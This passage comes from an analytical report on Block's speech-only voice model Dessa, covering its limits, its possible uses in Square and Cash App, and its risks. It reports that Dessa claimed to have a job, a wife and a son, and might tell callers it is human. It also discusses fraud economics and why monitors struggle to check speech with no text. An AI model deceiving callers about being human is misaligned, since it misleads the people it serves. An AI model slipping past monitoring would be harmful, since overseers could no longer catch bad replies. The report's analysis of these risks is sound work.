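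Dessa is almost certainly well behind the leading commercial systems in knowledge. GPT-Live-1 can search the web and consult one of OpenAI's strongest text models during a conversation, while Dessa has only what it learned from recordings. The comparison with PersonaPlex is less certain because that model is also weak, but PersonaPlex did start from a text model and can use facts that a developer puts in its instructions, such as a restaurant's prices.

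**Reliability.** Nobody knows how often Dessa makes mistakes, and people's liking for a voice model doesn't show how reliable it is. In the September results, volunteers liked a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live best, but it completed only 75% of its tasks, while a version of Grok Voice that came ninth for preference completed 95%. Trying to improve reliability can also make a model less popular, and the reverse. In November, the version of Gemini 3.8 Live that reasons for longer scored 69% on customer service, against 30% for the ordinary version. But its preference rating was 108 points lower, which implies that people would choose the ordinary version about 65% of the time.

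Dessa also seems harder to control. ChatGPT users choose from nine set voices, and PersonaPlex keeps to the role and voice it is given. Dessa picks its own voice and personality, and has sounded like different people in different clips. Block presents this as a strength, and it may be one for research. But a business would want to be sure that the same character would answer every call. It would also need a large sample of conversations that weren't hand-picked, because a model that made no serious mistakes in a hundred conversations could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%.

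**Availability.** Dessa is clearly the least available of these models. OpenAI made GPT-Live available to free and paying ChatGPT users. Since September, developers have also been able to add GPT-Live-1 to their own products for five cents a minute, plus the cost of the text model. Developers can download PersonaPlex and adapt it. NVIDIA limits Nemotron 3 VoiceChat to evaluation, but NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs Voicechat* (2026) says that model's July successor is ready for commercial use.

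Running on a laptop could give Dessa one advantage over GPT-Live, by avoiding network delays and keeping the conversation private. GPT-Live has to send a user's speech to OpenAI's servers and stream the reply back, as OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* explains. PersonaPlex might share Dessa's advantage. Its 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it would fit in the same laptop's memory, but it might not run fast enough there to hold a conversation.

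## What could Dessa do for Square and Cash App?

Block has four AI products that Dessa might improve: telephone ordering and a talking kiosk for restaurants, an assistant for Square's merchants, and an assistant for Cash App's customers. Block has not said that any of them uses Dessa. Telephone ordering looks like the best fit, because good timing matters most on a call. Dessa would still need other software to look up the menu, record the order and take payment.

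### The products Block already has

Square announced AI telephone ordering on 8 October 2025, a year before Dessa. It said the service would answer every call, even at the busiest hours, and send confirmed orders straight to the kitchen or till. Square's setup guide, *Take orders with AI powered voice ordering*, describes a narrower service that takes pickup orders and answers questions about the items on sale, but isn't trained to handle opening hours, reservations or catering. It works only on a telephone number that Square supplies.

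Square may not own the model behind its telephone ordering service. Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, reported that Square built its first merchant assistant on another company's foundation model, a large model that can be adapted to many uses. The magazine called telephone ordering "closely related", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it also uses another company's model.

The Square Kiosk went on sale on 14 October 2026, nine days before Block presented Dessa. Customers can talk to it, tap its 21.5-inch screen or switch between the two. It answers questions about the menu, changes dishes on request and suggests extras based on what is already in the order. Fast Casual's *Square launches AI voice-ordering kiosk for restaurants* (2026) gives the price as $1,999, plus $99 a month for software and a Square subscription of at least $49 a month. PYMNTS's *Block’s Dessa Fixes the Conversation,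 Not the Checkout* (2026) reports that voice ordering works only in English and only in the United States. It also describes the kiosk and Dessa as separate developments with no announced integration.

The merchant assistant has had three names in less than 18 months. It entered public beta as Square AI in June 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Square Adds AI-Powered Insights and Voice Ordering for Local Businesses*. It became Managerbot in the spring of 2026 and Squaremates on 12 November, Fast Casual's *Square’s AI takes on menu, labor, marketing tasks for restaurant operators* (2026) reported. Squaremates is available to all American merchants. It can find customers who have stopped coming and draft a campaign to win them back, edit a whole catalogue at once, or compare labour costs with sales and propose a cheaper staff schedule.

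Managerbot ran on rented models. VentureBeat's *Block introduces Managerbot, a proactive Square AI agent* names Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT family. Willem Avé, who leads Square's work on AI, argued that Block's advantage lay in the software around those models, much of it from goose. Squaremates probably works the same way, since Dorsey treats text models as interchangeable.

Cash App introduced its own assistant, Moneybot, to a limited group of customers in November 2025. Moneybot answers questions about their income and spending. According to VentureBeat, Block used what it learned from Moneybot when it built Managerbot. It is unclear whose models Moneybot uses or how many customers now have it.

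Telephone ordering and the first versions of both assistants came out long before Dessa, so they must have started with other models. Block could have switched one of them to Dessa since then, but it would probably have announced the change.

### One telephone order from greeting to payment

Suppose a woman calls a deli to order two turkey sandwiches (one without mayonnaise), a soup, a salad and a lemonade. The table shows what each stage of the call requires.

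| Stage | What it needs | Could Dessa do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant greets her, waits while she thinks and stops when she cuts in | Natural timing | Probably |
| She asks which soup is on today | An accurate, current menu | No |
| She orders, then changes one sandwich | A structured order | It could follow her, but not enter the order |
| She asks what it comes to | Prices, tax and discounts | No |
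| She checks that everything is right | A reliable list of what the system recorded | Only if it received the list |
| She pays | A card charge | No |
| The kitchen starts work | The order in the restaurant's system | No |

A structured order is a list that a till can read. Each entry gives a menu item, its size, the quantity and any changes. Dessa might understand "actually, no mayo on one of those" and reply "got it", but it produces only sound, so the till still wouldn't receive a structured order.

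During a call, Square's existing service texts the customer a link to an online basket, where she can correct the order and pay without reading a card number aloud. The kitchen doesn't see the order until she has paid. This helps catch mistakes, but she needs a mobile phone and a free hand to use the link.

Sellers described the results on Square's forum, in replies to *Join our Alpha for AI-powered Voice Ordering*, a thread by senem and LaurenSQ of Square's product staff. A juice bar found that the line went silent for five to nine seconds when a caller chose a size. Another restaurant complained that the assistant sometimes hung up without warning. Many callers were driving and couldn't safely open a payment link, and people on landlines never received one. These few sellers were using early versions, so their experiences don't show how well the service works today. According to one late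 post, development seemed to have stalled, and according to another, the service had stopped working altogether.

Dessa might say "a large, let me see" during the silence so that the caller knew the line was still open, but it probably wouldn't shorten the delay. The silence came at the step of choosing a size, which suggests that the system was checking something in the menu, and a more fluent voice would still have to wait for the answer.

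Several of the other complaints have nothing to do with speech, so a more human voice would not fix them. A restaurant in Ohio reported that the service charged sales tax on takeaway food that should have been exempt. Max's Deli updated its soups, and hours later the assistant still said it didn't know them. Sellers also wanted a way to transfer difficult calls to staff, which Square said it was working on.

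Max's Deli later used a rival service, Loman, for two months and praised its quick replies and natural sound. The deli's owner still didn't expect to earn back the cost, partly because callers hung up when they realised that they weren't talking to a person. Dessa might keep more callers on the line, but if it did so only by fooling them, Block would face the question of whether to tell them that they're talking to an AI.

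### How small mistakes add up

PYMNTS lists turning spoken requests into accurate orders among the obstacles voice commerce has faced for a decade. Even small error rates add up over an order. Suppose an assistant hears each item correctly 97% of the time and mistakes are independent. It would get all five of the woman's items right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵), so about 14% of such orders would contain an error. At 99% accuracy per item, the share would fall to about 5%.

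Real orders are more complicated than this. If each item also has a size and one change, the assistant has 15 details to get right. About 37% of orders would then contain an error at 97% accuracy per detail, and 14% at 99%. Without test results, nobody outside Block knows how accurate Dessa would be, or whether it would be more accurate than the model Square uses now.

The texted basket lets customers catch many of these errors before they reach the kitchen. If customers noticed four mistakes out of five, the simple five-item order would go wrong about 3% of the time at 97% accuracy. Charging a stored card at the end of the call would be more convenient for drivers, but it would remove this check. The assistant would then need to read the order back from the system's own record, because a model that relied on its memory of the call might repeat the same mistake.

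### Connecting Dessa to the menu and the till

Square has already built much of what an outside AI needs to place an order. In July, it announced an app for ChatGPT and a plug-in for Anthropic's Claude that send orders into restaurants' existing online ordering systems, Food On Demand (2026) reported. When Square launched Squaremates, it also improved its connection for merchants' own AI tools. That connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to software. All of these routes take written instructions, and Square still lacks a link between them and a model that works only in sound.

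#### A second model that listens and acts

Block could leave Dessa as it is and run another system alongside it. A speech recogniser would transcribe the call, and a text model would look up the soup, fill the basket and send the payment link. GPT-Live divides the work similarly.

Getting information back to Dessa would be harder. A synthetic voice might have to read the answer to it on an audio track that the caller couldn't hear. At an ordinary speaking rate, "the soup today is lentil and it contains celery" takes nearly four seconds. Speeding up the recording would help, but Block would first have to train Dessa to treat the extra voice as a source of facts rather than a third person in the conversation.

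Dessa would keep its timing and expressiveness, the main attraction of this design, but it could answer before the text model had found the facts. If a caller asked whether a sauce contained peanuts, Dessa might say "no, you're fine" because people in its training recordings often said reassuring things. The text model could find the correct answer two seconds later, after the caller had moved on. The two models could also handle the order differently, with Dessa confirming a large lemonade while the text model entered a small one.

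#### Training Dessa to take actions

Block could instead train Dessa further to produce written commands alongside its speech. Moshi already predicts the text of its own words while it talks, so the general approach is feasible. Dessa might then add a sandwich to the basket while saying "got it", without waiting for a second model whose output could conflict with what Dessa had said.

This would require many recordings of calls, with each request matched to the correct action. Square may have a useful source of such recordings. According to one seller on its forum, the service warns callers that it is recording them, and every successful call ends with a basket that the customer has checked and paid for. That basket is a good record of what the caller meant. However, it is unclear whether callers have agreed to this use of their voices. One of the speakers in these recordings is also a machine,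 which sometimes goes silent for nine seconds.

Menus are also awkward for a model without text. A menu with 80 items, each described in 15 words, has 1,200 words, or about 1,600 tokens for a text model. Reading it aloud takes eight minutes, or about 48,000 codes with a codec like the one in Human-1, and the restaurant would have to read it aloud again whenever the menu changed. Block would almost certainly give Dessa some ability to read instead. Dessa would then no longer be a speech-only model, and the extra training might make its manner somewhat less natural, since models often lose old skills as they learn new ones.

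#### Using Dessa only as a voice

The safest design for accuracy would have a text model write every word and Dessa read them aloud. The restaurant could check the wording, and Dessa couldn't make up a dish. But this is close to a cascaded voice system, which has delays and relies on a text model that can't hear the customer. Dessa might add a warm tone, but it would no longer control what is said or when. Block would also still have to train it to read a script, which an ordinary speech synthesiser can already do.

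Adding a second model that listens to the conversation therefore seems the most sensible first experiment. It would preserve what is unusual about Dessa and fit Block's policy of renting text models. Block would have to stop Dessa from stating prices or ingredients before they had been looked up on the menu, which may be difficult because one of Dessa's selling points is that nobody steers it.

### Merchants and Cash App customers

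Squaremates would gain less from Dessa than a restaurant's telephone line would, because its most useful results are charts, schedules and email campaigns, which are easier to judge on a screen than by ear. A café owner whose hands are busy might like to ask how Tuesday's sales compared with last week's, but almost any voice model could read out the answer.

Square described the principle behind Managerbot as "it proposes, the seller decides". Approval is harder to recognize in speech than on a screen, where the seller presses a button. A seller who says "yeah" while an assistant explains a price rise may only mean "I'm listening". A full-duplex model that has learned from real conversation might tell the difference better than other models. Even so, Block would be wise to have the assistant ask for a separate, explicit yes before changing 200 prices.

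Moneybot could reach far more people than Squaremates could. Speech would be convenient for quick questions, although few people want to hear their bank balance read aloud in public. Every figure in Moneybot's answers would have to come from the customer's account records, so it would need the same kind of link to text and tools as a restaurant's order line.

Customer support may suit Dessa better. A man who has just sent his rent money to the wrong person will probably sound frightened, which a transcript wouldn't show. An assistant that noticed could stop offering menu options and transfer him to a member of staff. It wouldn't need to access his account or know very much. This use is the closest to Block's own safety argument, but it depends on Dessa's untested ability to recognise emotion. Mistaking a frightened customer for a calm one would do more harm here than in a sandwich order.

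### Running the model in the shop

IT之家 suggests that running Dessa locally could make voice products cheaper. To test this, suppose a restaurant handles two hours of calls a day, or 3,600 minutes a month. At GPT-Live-1's price of five cents a minute, the calls would cost $180 a month, plus the cost of the text model.

Apple's cheapest M4 Max laptop cost $3,199 when it went on sale in 2024. Spread over three years, that is about $89 a month, and electricity would add a dollar or two. The restaurant would therefore save about $90 a month if Block charged nothing for Dessa and the text model cost the same either way. Below about 1,800 minutes a month, or an hour a day, the cloud service would be cheaper.

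But calls don't arrive evenly. If half the day's calls came at random in a two-hour rush and the laptop could handle only one at a time, about one caller in three would find it busy. A second laptop would reduce that to about one in thirteen but use up the saving. Apple's M4 Max desktop cost less, at $1,999, so two of those would still save nearly $70 a month. Block has not said whether one machine can handle several calls at once.

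Either way, accuracy matters much more than hosting costs. If those 3,600 minutes were 1,200 three-minute calls, each for five items, then raising per-item accuracy from 97% to 99% would prevent about 110 faulty orders a month, not counting mistakes that customers would catch when checking their baskets. Almost any restaurant would pay $90 for that.

The gain in privacy would be clearest at a kiosk, which could process a customer's voice inside the restaurant and then discard the audio. It would be smaller on the phone, because a call crosses the network before it reaches the shop. And if Dessa depended on a text model in the cloud, a transcript would still leave the building.

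The kiosk would again work better than telephone ordering if the internet failed. It could keep talking to customers if the menu and order-taking software were also stored locally. Square lets many merchants accept card payments offline and process them later, so the restaurant might be able to keep selling. Telephone orders would probably stop, because the service relies on an internet-connected number and an online basket. Local machines can also fail. If the restaurant's only laptop broke on a Friday evening, its calls would go unanswered, while a cloud company can move the work to another server.

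All of this depends on a much more powerful computer than most shops have at the till. An M4 Max-class machine costs at least as much as a Square Kiosk, including its screen and card reader. Square also sells Kiosk Lite, an app that turns an iPad into a self-service till for as little as $30 a month. A merchant who chose it to save money is unlikely to buy a $3,199 laptop to run Dessa.

Memory speed explains part of the difference. To produce each slice of speech, a typical model has to read nearly all its parameters from memory. If Dessa took up 14 gigabytes, like PersonaPlex, and worked at 12.5 slices a second, the computer would have to read 175 gigabytes a second. An M4 Max can read at least 410 gigabytes a second, but a good phone can read only roughly 60 to 80 and usually doesn't have 14 gigabytes of memory to spare.

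Compression could let the best phones run such a model. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two would shrink the model to 3.5 gigabytes and lower the reading speed it needs to about 44 gigabytes a second. That might make the voice less expressive, and a long conversation would still heat the phone and drain its battery. Cheaper phones and card terminals would need a much smaller model. Until Block has one, it could offer Dessa in Cash App only from its own servers. Block would then have to pay for every minute of conversation, and customers' voices would leave their phones.

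## What harm could a human-sounding voice do, and what has Block done about it?

Dessa has probably done very little harm, because only a few researchers can talk with it. A wider release could make telephone fraud cheaper, mislead honest callers, encourage lonely people to depend on the model and spread stereotypes from its training recordings. Block has restricted access and asked outsiders to look for dangers, but by early December 2026 neither the company nor its testers appeared to have published any findings.

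### Cheaper telephone fraud

Croucher argues that a robotic voice used to be a safety feature because people who heard it knew at once that they weren't talking to a person. This protection was always partial, since most telephone fraudsters are people. A model like Dessa would mainly change the cost of each call.

Croucher cites a 2012 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research on why email fraudsters tell such absurd stories about Nigerian princes. Answering each reply takes the fraudster time, and a ridiculous story puts off everyone except the most gullible. A fraudster with a machine that can talk all day no longer needs to be selective.

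Suppose a fraudulent call lasts ten minutes and one in 500 brings in $300, an average of 60 cents a call. If the caller is a person paid $6 an hour, each call costs $1 and the scheme loses money. At GPT-Live-1's basic price of five cents a minute, a call costs 50 cents and the scheme makes a small profit. A $3,199 laptop running a model like Dessa day and night for three years would cost about two cents a call. OpenAI can also close a fraudster's account, but no provider can shut off a model running on the fraudster's own laptop.

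This kind of fraud only needs a voice that sounds human. Copying a particular person's voice is a separate ability, and Block has not shown Dessa doing it. In 2025, an impostor copied Marco Rubio's voice when contacting three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Robocalls imitated Joe Biden's voice two days before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, and a consultant said they cost him $150. The Rubio impostor only left voicemails, but Croucher expects the next impostor to hold a conversation, which would take a system that can both sound human in conversation and copy a particular voice. Dessa might be able to do both, because speech models that continue a recording often keep the speaker's voice, but no public evidence shows whether it can.

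Cloned voices still appear to account for a small share of reported fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. "Distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million. The table compares AI-related losses with all losses for several kinds of fraud.

| Reported to the FBI in 2025 | All losses | Losses where the victim mentioned AI | Share |
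|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (false payment requests to companies) | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Impersonating the government | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

The figures in the AI column are almost certainly too low because, as SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) points out, they include only cases in which the victim noticed the AI and reported it. The better a synthetic voice is, the less likely its victims are to be counted. Some people may also blame AI wrongly, but that error is probably smaller. The figures cover all AI, including written messages and fake videos, and the FBI has too little earlier data to show a trend. People aged 60 and over made 14% of the AI-related complaints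 but suffered 39% of the losses.

The FBI advises people to listen to a caller's tone and choice of words, which is poor protection against a model trained to get both right. Croucher prefers the FBI's other suggestion, that families agree on a secret word in advance. This works however good the voice is, because the caller has to know the word.

### Why payments raise the stakes

A Cash App payment usually arrives within seconds, and the sender normally can't cancel it. American law requires payment companies to investigate transfers that a customer didn't authorise, such as those made by a thief who took over the account. The law gives much weaker protection to a customer who pressed "send" herself because a convincing voice told her to.

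Fraudsters have already deceived Cash App customers by phone without cloning any voices. For years, the phone number on the back of Cash App's debit card played a recorded message that sent customers back to the app. Customers who searched online for a better number often found fraudsters posing as Cash App staff, according to the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance. The fraudsters talked them into giving up passwords and other details. A model like Dessa would let one criminal answer hundreds of such lines at once, in any accent the model had learned.

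The Next Web's *Jack Dorsey's Block settles Cash App fraud claims with 46 states* (2026) reported that Cash App had no live support number until 2021, although investigators said Block had known about the gap since 2018. Block also ran a promotion called Cash App Fridays, in which customers posted their account names publicly for a chance to win money. Fraudsters then told them they had won. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $45 Million from Block for Enabling Fraud* (2026) says Block knew about this, kept the promotion going and trained staff to expect the victims' complaints.

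On 16 January 2025, the CFPB ordered Block to pay a $55 million penalty and between $75 million and $120 million in refunds and other redress. Claim Depot's *Cash App parent Block paying out $175 million in CFPB settlement* reports that Block neither admitted nor denied the findings and that customers began to receive cheques on 8 June 2026. A month later, Block agreed to pay 46 states another $45 million over similar failures, again without admitting wrongdoing. According to Saul Ewing's *Cash App Parent Company to Pay $45 Million to 46 States*, that settlement also commits Block to paying at least $75 million of the federal redress. That commitment matters because the federal government has since dropped many other CFPB cases.

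Two earlier penalties, $80 million to a group of states and $40 million to New York's financial regulator, concerned controls against money laundering. The four cases together cost at most $340 million, about a tenth of Block's gross profit in one recent quarter. Block told The Next Web that the latest case mainly concerned historical aspects of its business, and pointed to its spending on customer service and consumer protection.

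The settlements also restrict how Block could use Dessa. The CFPB order requires customer service from a live person around the clock, and the state settlement requires a real person to be available by telephone for at least 13.5 hours a day. However human Dessa sounded, it could greet callers and transfer them but couldn't replace the staff.

### Callers who think they are talking to a person

Honest companies can mislead people too. A person asked "Are you a real person?" would naturally answer "Yeah, why?" A model trained only on human conversation to predict likely replies may give the same answer. Dessa has already claimed to have a job, a wife and a son.

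Block could train Dessa to answer truthfully when callers ask whether it is an AI, or play a recorded announcement before each call. The announcement is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model. But restaurants may lose business if callers hang up, as the deli owner's callers did on a rival company's AI. A restaurant therefore has a reason not to tell callers they are talking to an AI unless the law requires it.

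Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design systems that talk with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must also mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect. An amendment in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but kept the duty to inform people. It also gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, but Dessa, released in October, would not have qualified for this extension. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act largely exempts research before a product reaches the market, so these rules probably don't apply to the current preview.

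The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. The table shows how the main European duty and several American ones apply to a restaurant that answers its phone with a model like Dessa.

| Rule | What it requires | Would it cover the restaurant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people they are dealing with AI | Yes, in the EU |
| US federal robocall law | Get consent before calling people with an artificial voice, and identify the caller | No, because the customer makes the call |
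| Maine, since September 2025 | Tell consumers if they might mistake a chatbot, written or spoken, for a person | Yes |
| Utah, as narrowed in 2025 | Tell consumers if they clearly ask; some regulated professions must say so at the start | Only if the customer asks |
| New York and California laws on AI companions, since November 2025 and January 2026 | Tell users that the companion is not human, with some repeated reminders | No, because both exempt customer service |

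In February 2024, soon after the false Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the robocall law covers AI voices. That coverage has been less certain since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts needn't follow the commission's reading of the law. The state laws are under pressure too, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them.

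These rules won't make a fraudster disclose that his caller is a machine. They help indirectly, by getting people used to hearing an announcement from legitimate companies. Even then, someone who hears no announcement can't conclude that the voice is human.

### Emotional reliance

Dessa murmurs along while people talk, laughs with them and sounds moved by their news. In a friend, these are signs of attention and affection. A lonely person may respond as if to a friend, even knowing that Dessa is a machine, so disclosure doesn't remove this risk. Croucher sees a benefit too, and compares such a voice to a pet that can answer back.

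People already object when a company takes away a familiar voice. OpenAI plans to retire ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December 2026, and a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asks it to keep them. TechRadar's *'I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me'* reports that users are furious. Their reaction is evidence of attachment, but not necessarily of unhealthy dependence. People also complain when a company discontinues a favourite keyboard, and the petition mostly gives practical reasons for keeping the voices, such as work, education and accessibility.

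OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a more informative test in 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks. Voice at first appeared to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. The people who used the chatbot most were also lonelier, whether they used text or voice. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't prove that the chatbot made them lonely. The study also can't show what a voice as expressive as Dessa's would do over a year.

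Dessa's voice and personality change, which probably makes it harder to get attached to. A product would need a stable character, which would remove that obstacle. Running the model on the user's own machine would prevent a company from taking the voice away, but also from noticing if somebody talked to it for ten hours a day.

### The produce picker

The most criticized clip is the one in which Dessa says it is tired after picking produce. Caffier heard the cadence of an African American man in the voice. Dessa says "breh" and explains that he and his wife are naming their baby Darius Johnson. Caffier left readers to guess what the replies were like, and The News International's *Jack Dorsey's Block launches Dessa AI voice model, but users aren't happy* (2026) described the overall reaction to the launch as mixed. Block does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly.

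The objection to the clip is that a machine performed a Black identity and generated an accent, a job and a name that fit a stereotype. Nothing in the clip is insulting in itself. Many people pick produce, and an assistant that could speak only in a Californian newsreader's accent would also be biased.

Training only on speech makes a voice model more likely to pair certain accents with certain subjects. A cascaded voice system adds the accent last, so the accent can't influence what the system says. Dessa produces words and accent together, so if speakers with a certain accent often mention manual work in the recordings, the model learns to associate the two.

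It may even exaggerate the pattern. Developers often make a model favour its most likely choices to reduce mistakes. One common setting squares the probabilities before the model chooses. If 60% of the speakers with a given accent had manual jobs and 40% had office jobs, the model would then choose a manual job 69% of the time.

Testers can't tell from a single clip whether Dessa does this. They would need to start the same conversation several hundred times, note the accent and occupation each time, and compare the results with the training recordings. They should also change the caller's accent and check whether Dessa becomes less polite, patient or helpful.

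That last test matters especially to a lender, because American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or national origin, and an accent can reveal both. A transcript removes most of a customer's accent, but Dessa receives all of it. Block complains that text loses information, but that loss would be a useful safeguard if Block ever let Dessa discuss loans on Cash App.

### Supervising a model that has no text

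A cascaded voice system writes each reply as text before speaking it, so software can search the text for a threat, a card number or a false price and stop the reply before it is spoken. Moshi predicts text as it talks, which software could check in a similar way. Block describes Dessa as producing no text at any stage, so a supervisor can check only the audio.

Transcribing Dessa's speech works well for checking calls afterwards, since modern speech recognisers are cheap and accurate. It is harder to stop a bad sentence before the caller hears it. A five-word phrase takes about two seconds to say. Delaying Dessa's speech by that long would ruin its timing, but without the delay the check would come too late. Dessa can produce speech faster than real time, but if it gets far ahead, it can't take into account what the caller says next.

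Transcripts also leave out tone, as Block argues. "I'd hate for anything to happen to your account" could be sympathy or a threat. An audio classifier, a model trained to sort sounds into categories, might tell the difference. OpenAI used one for a related purpose in 2024, after it found that GPT-4o, then its main voice model, very occasionally imitated the user's voice. The classifier compared the output with the voices OpenAI had approved and stopped anything that differed too much from them. Block couldn't copy this directly while Dessa chooses its own voice, because Block would have no approved voice to compare it with.

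A monitor that relies on transcripts can be biased too. In 2020, Stanford researchers found that five leading speech recognisers got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognisers have improved greatly since then, but if some of that gap remains, such a monitor would be least reliable with voices like the one in the criticised clip.

Teaching Dessa to refuse dangerous requests may also take more work than teaching a text model. Developers usually teach text models with written examples of requests and suitable answers, and Block would need spoken ones. Block has not said whether Dessa had any such training. The model has no known access to tools or accounts, so it can only do harm through what it says. Monitoring would become much more urgent if Block connected it to payments.

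### Did the speakers agree?

Since Block hasn't said where Dessa's training recordings came from, nobody outside the company can tell whether the speakers consented. Block may have informed and paid them all. If it used podcasts or broadcasts, the speakers had agreed to be heard, but probably not to help build a voice model that talks like them. Permission from a podcast's owner might not cover its guests.

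Recordings of conversation are more personal than most written training data. They contain the speakers' voices, along with names and talk of illnesses and family quarrels, and a model can memorise parts of its training data. A speaker who later objected would have little chance of getting their voice removed from the model, because that could require retraining it.

Several American lawsuits now test what companies may do with recorded speech. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a continuing series of wiretapping claims against voice agents, meeting notetakers and similar products. *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* (Ruehr) describes a case that accuses the transcription company Otter.ai of training its tool on users' conversations. These allegations concern other companies, but Block could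 face similar claims if it trained Dessa on Square's recorded telephone orders. California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to agree to the recording.

Illinois has a separate law on voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. Companies need written consent to collect them, and people can claim at least $1,000 for a violation. It is unclear whether the audio tokens in a speech model would count as voiceprints. In *When a voice becomes data*, Yelovets concludes from the recent cases that companies should be able to document where voice data came from and what happened to it.

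If Block released Dessa publicly, it would have to disclose more about its training data. Since January 2026, California has required developers of publicly available generative AI to describe their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. The EU requires a public summary of the training content for general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate written or spoken language and took more than 10²³ calculations to train. Block's cabinet of processors could do about twice that many in a month, so Dessa could be above or below the threshold.

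### Block's precautions and its safety argument

Block's main precaution is to share the model only with a small group of safety researchers. Thurairatnam wrote that a model that learned to talk from sound alone is new territory and that the lab wants "outside eyes on it". This is a sensible start, and far safer than publishing the weights. But Block chooses the testers, and it has not said what they may test, whether they can publish freely or what result would delay a release. It also has not announced a watermark, a detector for Dessa's speech or rules on acceptable use.

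The startup Dessa faced a similar decision in 2019, when it imitated Joe Rogan's voice. It published the result but withheld the model, and warned that such technology could help somebody impersonate a politician to sway an election, Croucher recalls. The system read typed sentences in Rogan's voice but couldn't hold a conversation, which is almost the reverse of what Block has shown its new model can do. Two of the three engineers who built the Rogan system, Hashiam Kadhim and Rayhane Mama, are now on Block's team.

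The warning proved accurate less than five years later, when voters in New Hampshire heard the fake Biden voice, made with another company's software. Withholding the Rogan model kept one tool out of circulation and gave people some time to prepare, but it couldn't stop others from building similar ones. Restricting Dessa will probably have a similar effect. It is still worth doing because releasing the weights would be irreversible, and Dorsey's enthusiasm for open source makes a release a realistic possibility.

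Block's counterargument is that an AI that can hear distress is safer than one that can't. On Cash App's support line, such an AI might stop a fraud in progress by pausing the transfer when a frightened customer asks to raise her transfer limit. The FBI recorded about 4,700 complaints of account takeovers in 2025, with losses of $360 million, so preventing even a few would be valuable.

Many victims wouldn't sound distressed, however. Investment fraud causes the largest losses in the FBI's figures, and its victims are often hopeful or excited when they send the money. False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose ten callers in 10,000 are in real trouble, and the system flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. About 200 of its 209 alarms would be false. That is fine if an alarm only prompts the question "Is everything all right?", but not if it freezes the account. The New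 York Attorney General found that Cash App's automated locks had often kept customers from their money for weeks.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are exposed to a system intended to infer emotions from biometric data, which can include the voice. If Dessa were used to detect distress, Block might therefore have to tell callers both that they are talking to a machine and that it is analyzing their emotions. The Act also bans such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

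Block's argument does little to justify the way Dessa speaks, because detecting distress doesn't require a human-sounding voice. Most of the dangers come from that voice.
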